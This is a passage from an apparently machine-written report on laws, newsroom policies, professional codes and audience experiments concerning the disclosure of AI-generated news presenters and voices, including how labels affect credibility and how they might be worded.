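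Another Californian law, which took effect in January 2026, bars chatbots from misrepresenting themselves as doctors, nurses or other licensed professionals, according to KALW's *California has new AI safety laws this year* (2026). This addresses the problem of AI posing as a medical professional more directly than a label does.

**New York** has required advertisers since June 2026 to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement uses a "synthetic performer". The law applies to advertisements that reach people in New York, wherever the advertiser is based, according to Savare, Sterba and Tijani in *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*. SAG-AFTRA, the union for performers and broadcasters, was one of its biggest supporters, as Hughes (2026) reported in *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI*. The law covers invented performers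 whom viewers would not recognise as a particular person, and it exempts audio-only advertisements. A private hospital would therefore have to disclose a synthetic nurse in a television commercial, but could use her voice on the radio without disclosing it. The law probably does not cover a public vaccination campaign, because it addresses businesses selling goods or services.

New York's bill on AI disclosure in news would go further. The legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026 with backing from the Writers Guild of America and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. No other state bill on AI in news had advanced as far, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. The act would take effect 60 days after becoming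 law, so a newsroom with readers or listeners in New York should check the bill's status before settling a policy.

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) covers any news content available in the state that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Audio would need a spoken notice at the start, and other content would need a notice at the top. Unlike the Australian code, the bill expressly includes weather, traffic, sport and entertainment. The attorney general could seek a court order without proving that anyone was harmed. The penalty would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

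The bill's exemption for content "eligible for copyright registration" could undo much of this for synthetic presenters. American copyright requires a human author, so a station could argue that a synthetic voice needs no notice when it reads a script written by a journalist. The attorney general might answer that the relevant content is the recording, which no human performed. The bill does not settle the point, although it lists voice actors among the workers it is meant to protect. The bill no longer includes two provisions from an earlier version, which would have required a human worker to review AI-made news before publication and barred employers from using AI to displace staff.

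Critics think even the shorter bill goes too far. R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) called it unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and predicted that it would burden the smallest outlets most. The American constitution protects editorial speech more strongly than advertising, which helps explain why the advertising law came first. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and said it might raise constitutional problems (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). That bill addressed software companies rather than newsrooms, so the veto is only weak evidence of what she will do with the FAIR News Act.

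### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty | Audio | News and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: radio code | Commercial radio stations | A synthetic host of a news or regular programme | Notice on air, online or in another suitable way | Covers news; does not reach the ABC, SBS or public agencies |
| China: labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | AI-generated or altered content, including text | Spoken notice or sound signal | No general exemption |
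| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Businesses offering AI products or services | Generative output, with a stricter duty if it is realistic | Notice that users can readily recognise | No news exemption, but mere users of a tool have no duty |
| India: IT rules | Online services; uploaders declare on the largest platforms | Realistic synthetic audio or visuals | Spoken notice before the content | No general exemption |
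| UK: Broadcasting Code | Broadcasters, where silence would mislead | Materially misleading or inaccurate content | No separate rule | Covers news; does not reach health agencies |
| US: federal rule on calls | Callers | An artificial voice in a call | Caller's identity at the start | Exempts emergencies and, on the FCC's reading, federal and state governments |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers | AI-generated images, video or audio | Hidden data; audible label optional | No duty on newsrooms or agencies that only use the tools |
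| California: patient communications | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | AI-generated clinical information | Spoken notice at start and end | Exempts messages that a licensed health worker has reviewed |
| New York: advertising law | Advertisers | A synthetic performer | Exempts audio-only advertisements | Probably does not reach public health campaigns |
| New York: FAIR News Act (bill) | News media | Content substantially created by generative AI | Spoken notice at the start | Exempts content eligible for copyright |

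An institution that publishes in several countries can meet most of the disclosure rules in the table with one version of each recording if it opens the audio with a spoken disclosure, keeps the supplier's hidden data in the file and answers the platform's upload question truthfully. The main additions are a second notice at the end for Californian patients and consent for telephone calls.

### What newsrooms allow

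Newsrooms set their own policies on what to tell audiences where the law leaves them the choice. Some organisations ban synthetic presenters, some allow them with a senior editor's approval, and others focus on labelling.

iHeartMedia, the largest American radio group, has one of the clearest bans. In November 2025 it told staff that its stations do not use AI-generated personalities, and it had presenters describe the service on air as "guaranteed human". A producer can apply this rule without asking anyone. It is also a marketing promise, which the company could drop once it stopped being useful.

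Under rules published in June 2023, CBC News, part of Canada's public broadcaster, will not use AI to recreate a journalist's voice or likeness except to show audiences how the technology works. Even then, both the standards office and the journalist must agree. The rules also forbid synthetic voices for confidential sources, whose identities CBC protects with older methods such as blurring and voice modulation. CBC must fully disclose any other AI-generated content before people read, watch or hear it. These rules are stricter than Article 50, which does not ban cloning a journalist or require her consent.

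CBC's policy is precise but restrictive. Its rule on clones seems to exclude dubbing a correspondent's report into another language in her own voice, even if she has asked for it and a translator has checked every word. Such a policy would also have been difficult for the Venezuelan journalists who used synthetic presenters to avoid prison. A newsroom copying it might add an exception for dangerous situations and name the person who can grant it.

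Canada's community stations have taken a softer position. *NCRA says "no" to using AI to clone radio host voices* (Organ, 2024) reports that Barry Rooke, president of the National Campus and Community Radio Association, called non-human on-air talent undesirable but thought AI could help stations in other ways. Station managers can infer from "undesirable" that their colleagues would disapprove, but it is unclear whether they may still use synthetic hosts.

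The Guardian's 2023 principles allow significant AI-generated elements only where there is a specific benefit, human oversight and explicit permission from a senior editor, and they commit the paper to being open with readers. Requiring permission suits unusual cases, because an editor has to hear the reasons and can refuse. It works less well for routine ones, such as a synthetic voice reading out articles. The principles do not settle whether the voice is a "significant element" when AI did not write the words, and if an editor approves the whole "listen" feature once, editors might never review it again.

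The New York Times puts more weight on explanation. In its 2024 principles on generative AI, it promises to tell readers how journalists produced a piece and, where they made substantial use of AI, how human oversight reduced the risks. This is useful to readers of a long investigation, but an editor using a synthetic newsreader would still have to work out whether "substantial" refers to the reporting, the script or the voice.

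The Associated Press's 2023 standards bar journalists from using generative AI to add or remove elements in photos, video or audio. The rule protects recordings of real events, so it would clearly stop an editor from inserting a sentence into a politician's speech. It is less clear whether it covers a wholly synthetic narration, which alters no recording.

### Professional codes

The codes of professional bodies are mostly older or more general than newsroom policies. Under the American Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code, members should "clearly label illustrations and re-enactments". An editor might call a replica made with the presenter's consent a re-enactment, but the presenter never read the bulletin, so there is nothing to re-enact. ARN's silence about Thy would have breached the code's broader instruction to be accountable and transparent, but that instruction doesn't specify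 whether a notice on a website would have been enough.

The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders launched with 16 partner organisations in November 2023, is more specific. Under the charter, media outlets should clearly separate recordings of the real world from synthetic content, and should not realistically impersonate real people. It makes no exception for people who consent. Read literally, it rules out Xinhua's replica of Qiu Hao and a hospital-style clone of a willing newsreader, both of which Article 50 would permit with a label. An invented presenter doesn't impersonate anyone, but might still conflict with the charter's warning about content that mimics real recordings.

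Under the International Communications Consultancy Organisation's 2023 Warsaw Principles, public relations agencies should disclose their use of generative AI, especially when they create "reality-like" content. A synthetic spokesperson is clearly such content, so an agency in Sydney should disclose one even in a radio advertisement, which the Australian code exempts. The principles do not specify when the agency must disclose this, or whether it must tell the public or only its client.

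Doctors get firm guidance on responsibility for AI but much less on how to present it to patients. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for disclosure and documentation when AI affects patient care, including communications with patients, but they emphasize decisions and records. A hospital could satisfy them with a paragraph in a consent form, even if a patient who later rang its helpline mistook the synthetic voice for a nurse. California's law on patient communications is more useful here because it specifies when the patient must hear the notice. The association's principles are broader than the law in one respect, because they do not automatically cease to apply once a clinician has reviewed the message.

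Voluntary rules most often go further than disclosure law on payment and consent. Radio World's *Thoughts on AI and the Law* advises American stations to follow SAG-AFTRA's principles on disclosure and pay. Gregg Skall, a broadcast lawyer, wants every station that uses AI to adopt a policy on disclosure, consent and compensation. In *Special Report*, Skall (2026) argues that stations should also obtain certifications from the companies that supply their programmes and advertisements. Certifications matter most in places like Australia, where reasonable reliance on a supplier's information can excuse a breach.

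A small institution can turn these codes into a workable policy by replacing their vague terms with specific requirements. It can define "appropriate transparency" as a spoken notice at the start of every episode, and "significant" AI use as any voice or face that an ordinary listener or viewer could take for a person, whoever wrote the script. It can replace "human oversight" with the job title of the person responsible. The policy should also cover weather, traffic and advertisements, because listeners do not know which parts of a broadcast the law exempts.

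## Estimating what a label does to credibility

Laws and codes determine whether an institution must disclose a synthetic presenter, but not how much disclosure will reduce credibility. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that 94% of people in the organisation's earlier research wanted journalists to be open about using AI. But when Trusting News, which advises newsrooms on earning trust, asked readers about disclosures on real stories, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. Researchers call this conflict the transparency dilemma. An institution facing it needs to know how much trust it will lose, and whether people who trust a bulletin less also stop listening to it.

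### Two effects that are easily confused

A synthetic presenter and the label disclosing it may each affect credibility. A synthetic voice that sounds flat or mispronounces a village's name may lose credibility even with listeners who don't suspect it is synthetic, and a label may lower the ratings of a flawless voice. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing human and synthetic voices, each with and without a label. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

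| | Audience told nothing | Audience told the presenter is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Human presenter** | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| **Synthetic presenter** | 4.9 | 4.6 |

In the left-hand column, neither audience has been told that AI is involved, so the loss of 0.1 is the effect of the synthetic presenter alone. The loss of 0.3 across the bottom row is the effect of the label, because both audiences hear the same recording. For the top right-hand figure, people were wrongly told that a human presenter was synthetic. An honest broadcaster wouldn't do this, but it lets researchers measure the effect of the belief without any flaws in a synthetic voice.

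Many studies compare only an unlabelled human presenter with a labelled synthetic one, here 5.0 with 4.6. This is the right comparison for an editor choosing between the two, but it cannot show how much of the lost credibility comes from the label. An editor who has already chosen a synthetic voice therefore cannot use it to estimate how much disclosure will reduce credibility.

### Experiments with artificial presenters

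In the newest test, listeners rated a synthetic voice almost the same as a human one until they learned which they had heard. Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) reports that Crowd React Media, an American audience research company, surveyed 1,326 weekly radio listeners in May and June 2026. Half heard a professional voice actor read a promotion for a petrol-card giveaway and a Mother's Day message, and the other half heard AI versions of the same scripts. On the first clip, 60% liked the human voice and 61% liked the synthetic one. The two voices' ratings for credibility, authenticity and professionalism were also within a few points of each other. The only statistically significant difference was that 33% found the actor funny, compared with 26% for the AI voice.

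Listeners could barely tell the voices apart. Of those who heard the actor, 59% identified him as human, and 55% of those who heard the AI version thought it was human too. The voice itself therefore seems to do a station little harm, at least in a short promotion, though reading bad news for half an hour is harder than sounding cheerful about petrol for a few seconds.

Crowd React then told each group whether the voice it had heard was synthetic or an actor's. Of those who had heard the synthetic voice, 25% felt more favourable towards the clip and 20% less favourable, while most reported no change. Of those who had heard the actor, 48% felt more favourable and only 4% less. Disclosing the synthetic voice did not produce a net loss in this test, but a station that labels one could still be viewed less favourably than a rival that truthfully promises a human voice, as iHeartMedia does.

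These figures are weaker evidence than the blind ratings because people were reporting how their own opinions had changed, and no group rated a clip that was labeled from the start. The comments also suggest that reactions depend on what the AI is used for. One respondent accepted it for "quick little blurbs or commercials" but not for an on-air personality. Another wrote that the station seemed to be "lying to listeners".

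On 23 May 2024, the Basque public station Euskadi Irratia broadcast more than three minutes of unlabelled European election coverage, written by a language model and read by cloned voices of three of its journalists. For *Noticias con inteligencia artificial*, Orbegozo Terradillos, Larrondo Ureta and Peña Fernández (2025) then played a 12-minute extract from the programme to 123 volunteers. Among the 98 who had not already heard about the experiment, 22% said they had clearly noticed the AI. Some of the station's listeners noticed something odd but blamed a faulty microphone or bad reception.

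The volunteers gave the AI items 4.69 out of 7 for clear diction, 4.00 for credibility and 1.92 for how involved they felt. The voices may not explain the low involvement score. No group heard the journalists read the same items, and a report on the technicalities of a European election might not have involved anyone. Regular listeners to the station noticed the AI more often than others (29% against 19%), as expected with familiar voices, but only 24 of the volunteers listened regularly.

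Other studies of artificial newsreaders include a human comparison but cannot isolate the label's effect. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro found similar levels of trust among 152 people who watched an AI-generated anchor and 154 who watched a human present the same video. But only the first group received a description of personalised news technology, and interest in that technology could have offset a dislike of the AI anchor.

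In an earlier experiment, summarised in the University of Florida's *Man vs. Machine*, students received a weather bulletin about preparing for a severe storm. They found the human newscaster more credible than the AI voice but rated both highly, and the type of newscaster made no difference to whether they intended to seek more information or follow the advice.

In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of disclosure in audio. He played 60 people the same AI-generated educational podcast and gave two groups different information about its origin. People who knew that AI had generated it felt less need to check its facts than people who believed it was human-made. They also tended to find the hosts more trustworthy and knowledgeable, though this difference could be due to chance. An experiment with about 30 people in each group will usually miss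 any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the effects of labels in larger studies are mostly a fraction of that size.

*AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy* describes a plan for the missing experiment on news presenters, which would show Americans two short bulletins by Xinhua's AI anchors, labelled for some viewers and unlabelled for others. The dental experiment did compare labelled and unlabelled versions of the same avatars, and the label's effect was too small and inconsistent to distinguish from chance.

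Results for one synthetic presenter may not hold for another, because people also respond to how a presenter is designed and how well it is made. In an experiment with 491 people, Baake, Schmitt and Metag (*Balancing realism and trustworthiness*) found that more realistic avatars were more trustworthy presenters of science. Xue, Li and Jin (*What Do You Think of AI?*, 2022) found that audiences were most attracted to female news anchors that did not look human but had humanlike voices. That finding concerns attraction, not trust, and synthetic faces have improved a great deal since 2022.

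In a study of 4,200 British news consumers, described by Lacroix for City, University of London, participants liked highly automated news videos less than human-made ones. But they liked automated videos that people had then edited about as much as the human-made ones. Some apparent prejudice against AI may therefore be a fair judgement of poor work.

### Evidence from text and images

The larger experiments concern text and images, so they are only indirect evidence about presenters. A label on an article usually means that software wrote the text, whereas a label on a synthetic newsreader may mean only that software read out a journalist's script. That could matter less to viewers, or it could matter more, since people grow attached to presenters in a way they rarely do to bylines.

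Early experiments mostly found that labels reduced belief or trust. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Longoni and colleagues found that people believed news less if they thought generative AI had written it. Members of the team argue in the Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* that the finding is even more relevant now that newsrooms worldwide use AI. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon tested real AI-generated journalism on Americans, who found labelled articles less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that an "AI-generated" label made people more sceptical of headlines, even true or human-written ones.

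Later findings are more mixed. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review of 47 studies, was able to classify AI authorship's effect on credibility in 28 of them. Most found either no effect or one that depended on circumstances such as the topic. Fewer found that AI authorship raised or lowered credibility. This count doesn't show that the penalty is zero, because it gives a small study that failed to detect an effect the same weight as a large one that ruled it out.

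One of the most reliable estimates comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). Most experiments on AI labels use people who volunteer for online panels, but this one drew 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. They read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it.

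The penalty was 0.16 points smaller among people who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI. This implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the penalty larger, and they suggest that it may have made AI seem more normal. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The same label might reduce credibility less today, although familiarity has not yet made people more comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

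Images are probably a better guide to synthetic presenters than text, because people expect a photograph, like a voice, to come from something real. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics, with one of four versions of its picture. Readers could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter.

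| Picture | Thought AI had made it | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label made a statistically significant difference to demand for the newsletter. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. It could have missed a drop in sign-ups from 37% to 32% caused by the label, a loss of about one new subscriber in seven.

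Many readers also seem to have missed or forgotten the label. Only about half of those shown it said afterwards that AI had made the picture, and nearly as many said the same about the uncredited real photograph. An unnoticed label can hardly change anyone's opinion, so the result leaves open whether readers who notice one mind it. A spoken sentence at the start of a bulletin would be harder to miss and could have a larger effect.

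Adena and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that AI images attract subscribers when readers don't notice they are AI-generated but put readers off when they do. Readers who thought their picture was AI-generated were less likely to want the newsletter. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture only after readers had decided about the newsletter. Readers who disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect AI.

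The apparent gain from unnoticed AI images comes from how the analysis groups readers. It compares readers who mistook an AI image for a photograph with readers who mistook a photograph for an AI image, so the two groups differ in what they believed as well as in what they saw. Among readers who believed they saw a photograph, demand was about the same whether the image was a photograph or AI-generated.

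Trusting News combined a newsroom survey with controlled experiments. For the survey, ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland added disclosures to real stories and invited readers to answer questions about them. The figures of 42% and 30% come from this survey. Its respondents chose to take part and were unusually well educated, and 30% of them thought newsrooms should never use AI. The survey also had no comparison group that read the same stories without a disclosure.

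The two experiments, which used broader samples of Americans, found smaller effects. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents slightly reduced trust in the news organisation. Disclosing AI drafts or summaries also reduced trust, but not by a statistically significant amount, and disclosing AI translation made virtually no difference. The translation result is encouraging for broadcasters that want to dub reports, although translating an article does not involve cloning anyone's voice. The summaries and translations also carried the names of real outlets, USA Today and Swissinfo, whose reputations may have reassured people.

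Experiments that only describe an outlet may exaggerate the penalty. *AI in the newsroom* (2026) gave 1,261 Germans descriptions of a fictional news site whose articles came from either generative AI or trained journalists. Participants trusted the AI site less, especially on politics. People who know almost nothing else about an outlet have to judge it by its use of AI, whereas an established broadcaster's audience can also draw on years of watching or listening to it.

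### Why a label lowers credibility

The most directly supported explanation is that people take "AI-generated" to mean that software did everything. Altay and Gilardi tested this by giving some participants a definition of the label. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, people were sceptical when they saw no definition or one that described extensive use of AI, but not when the definition described only limited help. A reader in the British image experiment made the same assumption unprompted, concluding from the label under the picture that AI had probably written the whole article.

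If audiences for a synthetic newsreader reason this way, they may conclude that no journalist was involved. Changing one word in the label may not correct that impression. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues put AI labels on real social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Posts labelled "edited by AI" lost as much credibility as those labelled "generated by AI".

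Another explanation is that people infer cost-cutting or a lack of effort. This is plausible, since the Reuters Institute found that people expect AI to make news cheaper and less trustworthy, but the evidence is less direct. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, people who read scenarios in which someone disclosed using AI saw the work as less typical, less committed and less authentic, and trusted the person less. A lack of commitment is close to a lack of effort, but it is not the same as saving money. Adena and colleagues suggest that readers may infer cost-cutting from AI images, but they did not ask readers about costs. Researchers could test the idea by giving groups different reasons for the same synthetic voice, such as saving a salary or protecting a reporter.

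The studies mostly found that labels did not lead people to check more facts or worry more about misinformation, as they probably would if they took the label as a warning that the content is unreliable. The label on the article about basic income did not increase concern about misinformation, and Hebbel-Seeger's listeners felt less need to check facts when they knew the podcast was synthetic. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) asked 40 readers about their decisions to check an article's sources, and interest in the topic was the main reason, ahead of trust.

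The CDC experiment offers some support for the warning explanation. People learned slightly less from posts with an AI label, but a similar badge stating that the post was not made with AI had no such effect, so the badge itself probably didn't distract them. They may have given the AI-labeled posts less attention because they expected less of them, as people would be expected to do after a warning about a single item.

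The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If listeners assume that the report was fully automated, the broadcaster can correct them by naming the journalist who wrote the script. A better label will not help if listeners correctly believe that the broadcaster is cutting costs.

### From ratings to behaviour

A listener can rate a labelled bulletin as less credible and still tune in the next morning. So far, studies that recorded behaviour have found little or no average effect from labels, but most could have missed a modest one. The largest of these studies is the newsletter experiment. In the CDC experiment, Long and colleagues counted how often people clicked a link for more information and found no difference. But people clicked after fewer than one post in ten, and the estimate is so imprecise that the label could have halved or doubled the odds of a click.

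Labels also seem to have little influence on whether a message persuades people. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the experiment on policy messages by an AI or a human expert, more than 1,500 Americans changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whatever the label. Most of them believed the label, so they had noticed it, unlike the many readers who apparently overlooked the image label.

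Trust may matter more when people have to commit themselves. Readers in Prajod and Cools' study also decided whether to subscribe, and in interviews they gave trust as the main reason for their choice. A 2024 study of 599 people in Switzerland is titled *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, which suggests that better quality alone may not win back readers who object to AI.

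People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behaviour. About two in ten of the Basque volunteers said they would abandon an outlet that relied on generative AI, yet CADA's audience did not collapse after the press exposed Thy. Broadcasters' success stories need equal caution. Entravision, an American broadcaster, has openly paired a human host in Los Angeles with an AI co-host called Coyotec since 2025. Radio Ink reported that the company credited the pair with a 75% rise in weekly audience among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 between March and April 2026. But the pairing began the year before, so it does not explain why the audience jumped in that month.

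An institution with a large website or app can run its own test by randomly offering people either a labelled synthetic bulletin or a human one and counting how many return. In the EU, it generally can't publish an unlabelled synthetic version for comparison. Detecting a small loss takes many people. If 37% normally return, reliably detecting a fall to 35% takes about 9,000 people in each group. A national broadcaster could reach that number in a day, but a professional body might need a year.

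### The cost of being found out

A manager may leave out a label to protect credibility, but the audience may later find out. Long and colleagues measured the effect of that discovery. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four genuine CDC posts about subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. Some people saw an AI label from the start, while others saw either no mention of AI or a statement that the CDC had not used it. Another group saw the posts unlabelled, then read that news reports had revealed that the CDC had used AI and chosen not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, AI had not made any of the posts, so differences in quality could not affect the results.

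The label lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale compared with no disclosure. Exposure lowered it by a further 0.50 points, for a total loss nearly four times as large. The 0.18-point loss was statistically significant, so *The Disclosure Dilemma* slightly overstates the benefit of early disclosure when it describes it as preserving the institution's credibility.

The label also made the posts themselves less credible, again by 0.18 points, or 3% of the scale's range, which is close to the 4% loss for the article about basic income. The reported 17% loss of learning appears to refer to the odds of answering a question correctly. People got about 6.3 of 8 questions right on average, so the loss is only about a quarter of a question.

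News also seems to lose credibility when concealed AI use is revealed. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, Long (2025) reports preliminary results from 997 people showing that revealing it afterwards reduced the credibility of both the article and its source, while a byline crediting AI from the start had no significant effect on credibility.

The same pattern appears outside the media. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people. Students, for example, trusted a professor 16% less after learning that she used AI for grading. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

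The CDC figures allow a rough calculation of when concealment would lose less trust than disclosure. If disclosure lowers trust by 0.18 points and exposure lowers it by 0.68, concealment has the smaller expected loss only while the chance of exposure is below 0.18 ÷ 0.68, or about 26%. That chance accumulates, so a daily programme with a 1% chance of exposure each week would pass 26% after about seven months, roughly a month longer than Thy's secret lasted.

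The true threshold could be higher or lower. Everyone in the exposed group learned about the concealment immediately, whereas a real scandal reaches only part of an audience and may fade. But reporters can keep a real story going for weeks, and the experiment did not measure whether people began to doubt the CDC's later messages. The calculation also leaves out any legal penalty and the wrong done to people who never discover they were deceived.

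These experiments do not directly test what happens when an institution voluntarily admits to using an undisclosed synthetic presenter, because in the scenario reporters found out before the CDC admitted it. Schilke told Ober that exposure by a third party was the worst outcome for trust. A voluntary admission would therefore probably damage trust less than waiting to be exposed, but more than labeling the presenter from the first day would have.

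## Wording and placing the label

The wording of a synthetic presenter's label may affect credibility more than the decision to have one. Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026), in *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, put one of three labels on a short story about a fashion show. Readers rated its credibility at 5.03 out of 7 with the label "AI-influenced", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 3.85 with "AI-generated". The 1.18-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings is more than six times the 0.18 points that CDC posts lost by carrying an AI label in Long and colleagues' experiment.

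### Naming the part that AI made

Merle's team, at Florida State and Syracuse universities, analysed answers from 415 Americans in October 2025. About half saw the story as a Reuters report and the rest saw it on a marketing company's blog. The label did not significantly change how credible they found either source, so the wording mainly affected belief in the story.

The design probably exaggerated the differences between the labels. A footnote under every version mentioned all three terms, so readers could see that "AI-generated" was the strongest. Excluding the 85 people who misidentified the label or the format probably also widened the differences, because a label's wording can hardly affect someone who didn't take it in. Nobody saw the story without a label, so the study can't show whether "AI-influenced" lowers credibility.

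Other experiments, including the one on CDC posts, found little or no difference between wordings. In Long's preliminary results on news, neither a byline crediting AI alone nor one crediting AI and a human differed significantly from a human byline.

"AI-influenced" is the wrong label for a synthetic presenter, even if it does the least damage. Software generates the entire voice, but listeners could think that a person spoke and software cleaned up the recording. "AI-generated" on its own can overstate AI's role, because many people assume that AI also wrote the words. An institution can avoid both mistakes by saying what AI made and what people made.

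| What the audience hears or sees | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| An invented presenter with a journalist's script | "AI-generated presenter. Our journalists wrote the script." |
| A clone of an employee's voice | "This is an AI copy of Maria Costa's voice. She agreed to it but did not record this message." |
| A dubbed interview | "Maria Costa gave this interview in Portuguese. You are hearing a translation in an AI copy of her voice." |
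| An agent that answers questions | "You are talking to an AI system. No person has checked its answers." |

Institutions should agree on such phrases in advance, because people describe the same use of AI in different ways. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) asked 15 people who make online content to label three war-related images in a prototype social media feed. One image showed an airstrike and was entirely AI-generated. Nine people labelled it "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement", and one chose "audio cleanup", even though it was a still picture.

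### Deciding how much detail to give

Prajod and Cools tested whether a longer disclosure helps. Participants first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight more with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group instead saw a paragraph that listed the steps in which AI had helped, said that a human editor had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

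| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (3 to 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Share who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of articles whose source readers chose to check | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The paragraph lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Yet 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the paragraph to the single line, mostly because it seemed more open.

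These results are weak evidence against detail in general. The length, the assurance of human review and the contact address always came together, so any of them could have caused the drop. The articles without a disclosure always came first, and readers may have grown tired or more critical by the later ones. The participants also came from around a research campus, and all had some experience with AI tools.

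With about 17 people in each group, the study is too small to rule out that a single line also lowers trust, and a larger experiment suggests that it does. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, used a conjoint design, in which people judge items that differ in several features at once. Among 683 participants, every disclosure of a specific task lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news, some more than others. Editors should therefore choose a short notice because people can take it in quickly, without assuming that it leaves trust unchanged.

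Some details seem to help. According to Prajod and Cools, Toff and Simon found in an experiment that listing an AI-written article's sources reduced the loss of trust. LeeYouk cites a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told the images were used to protect someone's privacy than when told they were used to save money. The images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. A broadcaster that uses a synthetic voice to protect a reporter has good reason to say so in the label.

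Most other details can go on a linked page. In Prajod and Cools' study, eight of the 11 people who preferred the single line suggested a way to open a fuller explanation. The March 2026 draft of the EU Code (European Commission, 2026) reported that research pointed to "promising effects on trustworthiness" from an interactive label with a second layer, but acknowledged that not every deployer would have the technology. A radio station can achieve much the same with a short spoken notice and a page about how it makes its bulletins.

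Diagrams can convey more than a paragraph, but they can also mislead. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people four explanations of how journalists and AI had shared the work on an article: a paragraph, a timeline with icons of a person and a robot, a timeline of five production stages, and a chatbot with a menu of questions. The paragraph was the least effective. The chatbot gave the most depth, but people using it spent about 150 seconds on each article's disclosure and questions, compared with 110 to 116 seconds for the other formats.

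The person-and-robot timeline made mostly human articles seem to involve more AI than the other formats did. The timeline of production stages made mostly AI-written articles seem more human than the paragraph or the chatbot did. A publisher could therefore use an accurate diagram to make its journalists' contribution look larger than it was.

A good disclosure also does not make people believe a synthetic picture. In a second part of LeeYouk's study, 15 viewers judged nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. In 26 of the 135 ratings, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but did not trust the image. This is sensible, because learning exactly how someone made a false picture of an event is a reason to doubt it. A synthetic newsreader's face is not evidence for anything in the bulletin, so viewers gain more from details about the script and its sources than from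 details about how software made the face.

### Naming a responsible person

Audiences say they want to know who is responsible for an item. *Transparency is More Than a Label* (Cools, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups held with 21 Dutch people in the summer of 2024. One participant thought "generated by AI" belonged in the line that gives an article's author, date and place. In Prajod and Cools' study, some readers complained that the one-line disclosure gave no contact for errors and no assurance that a person had approved the article.

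There is less evidence that this information raises trust. The paragraph in Prajod and Cools' experiment included the assurance and the contact address, yet readers were still less willing to subscribe. But it did not name anyone, so the effect of naming a real editor is uncertain.

If the label names someone, a listener who hears a wrong dose or date knows whom to tell. That person should have checked the item and have the power to correct it. If staff face threats, the institution can give a job title and a monitored telephone number instead. A health agency should also give the date of approval.

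### Making the label visible

The Dutch focus groups generally wanted disclosures at the start of an item and in contrasting colours, because they thought people would overlook a small icon. One participant worried that an icon might scare readers off. The groups had just looked at AI-generated material from websites flagged by the rating company NewsGuard, including an invented story about Ukraine's president buying a yacht with American aid, so they may have been thinking more of fake news than of an established broadcaster.

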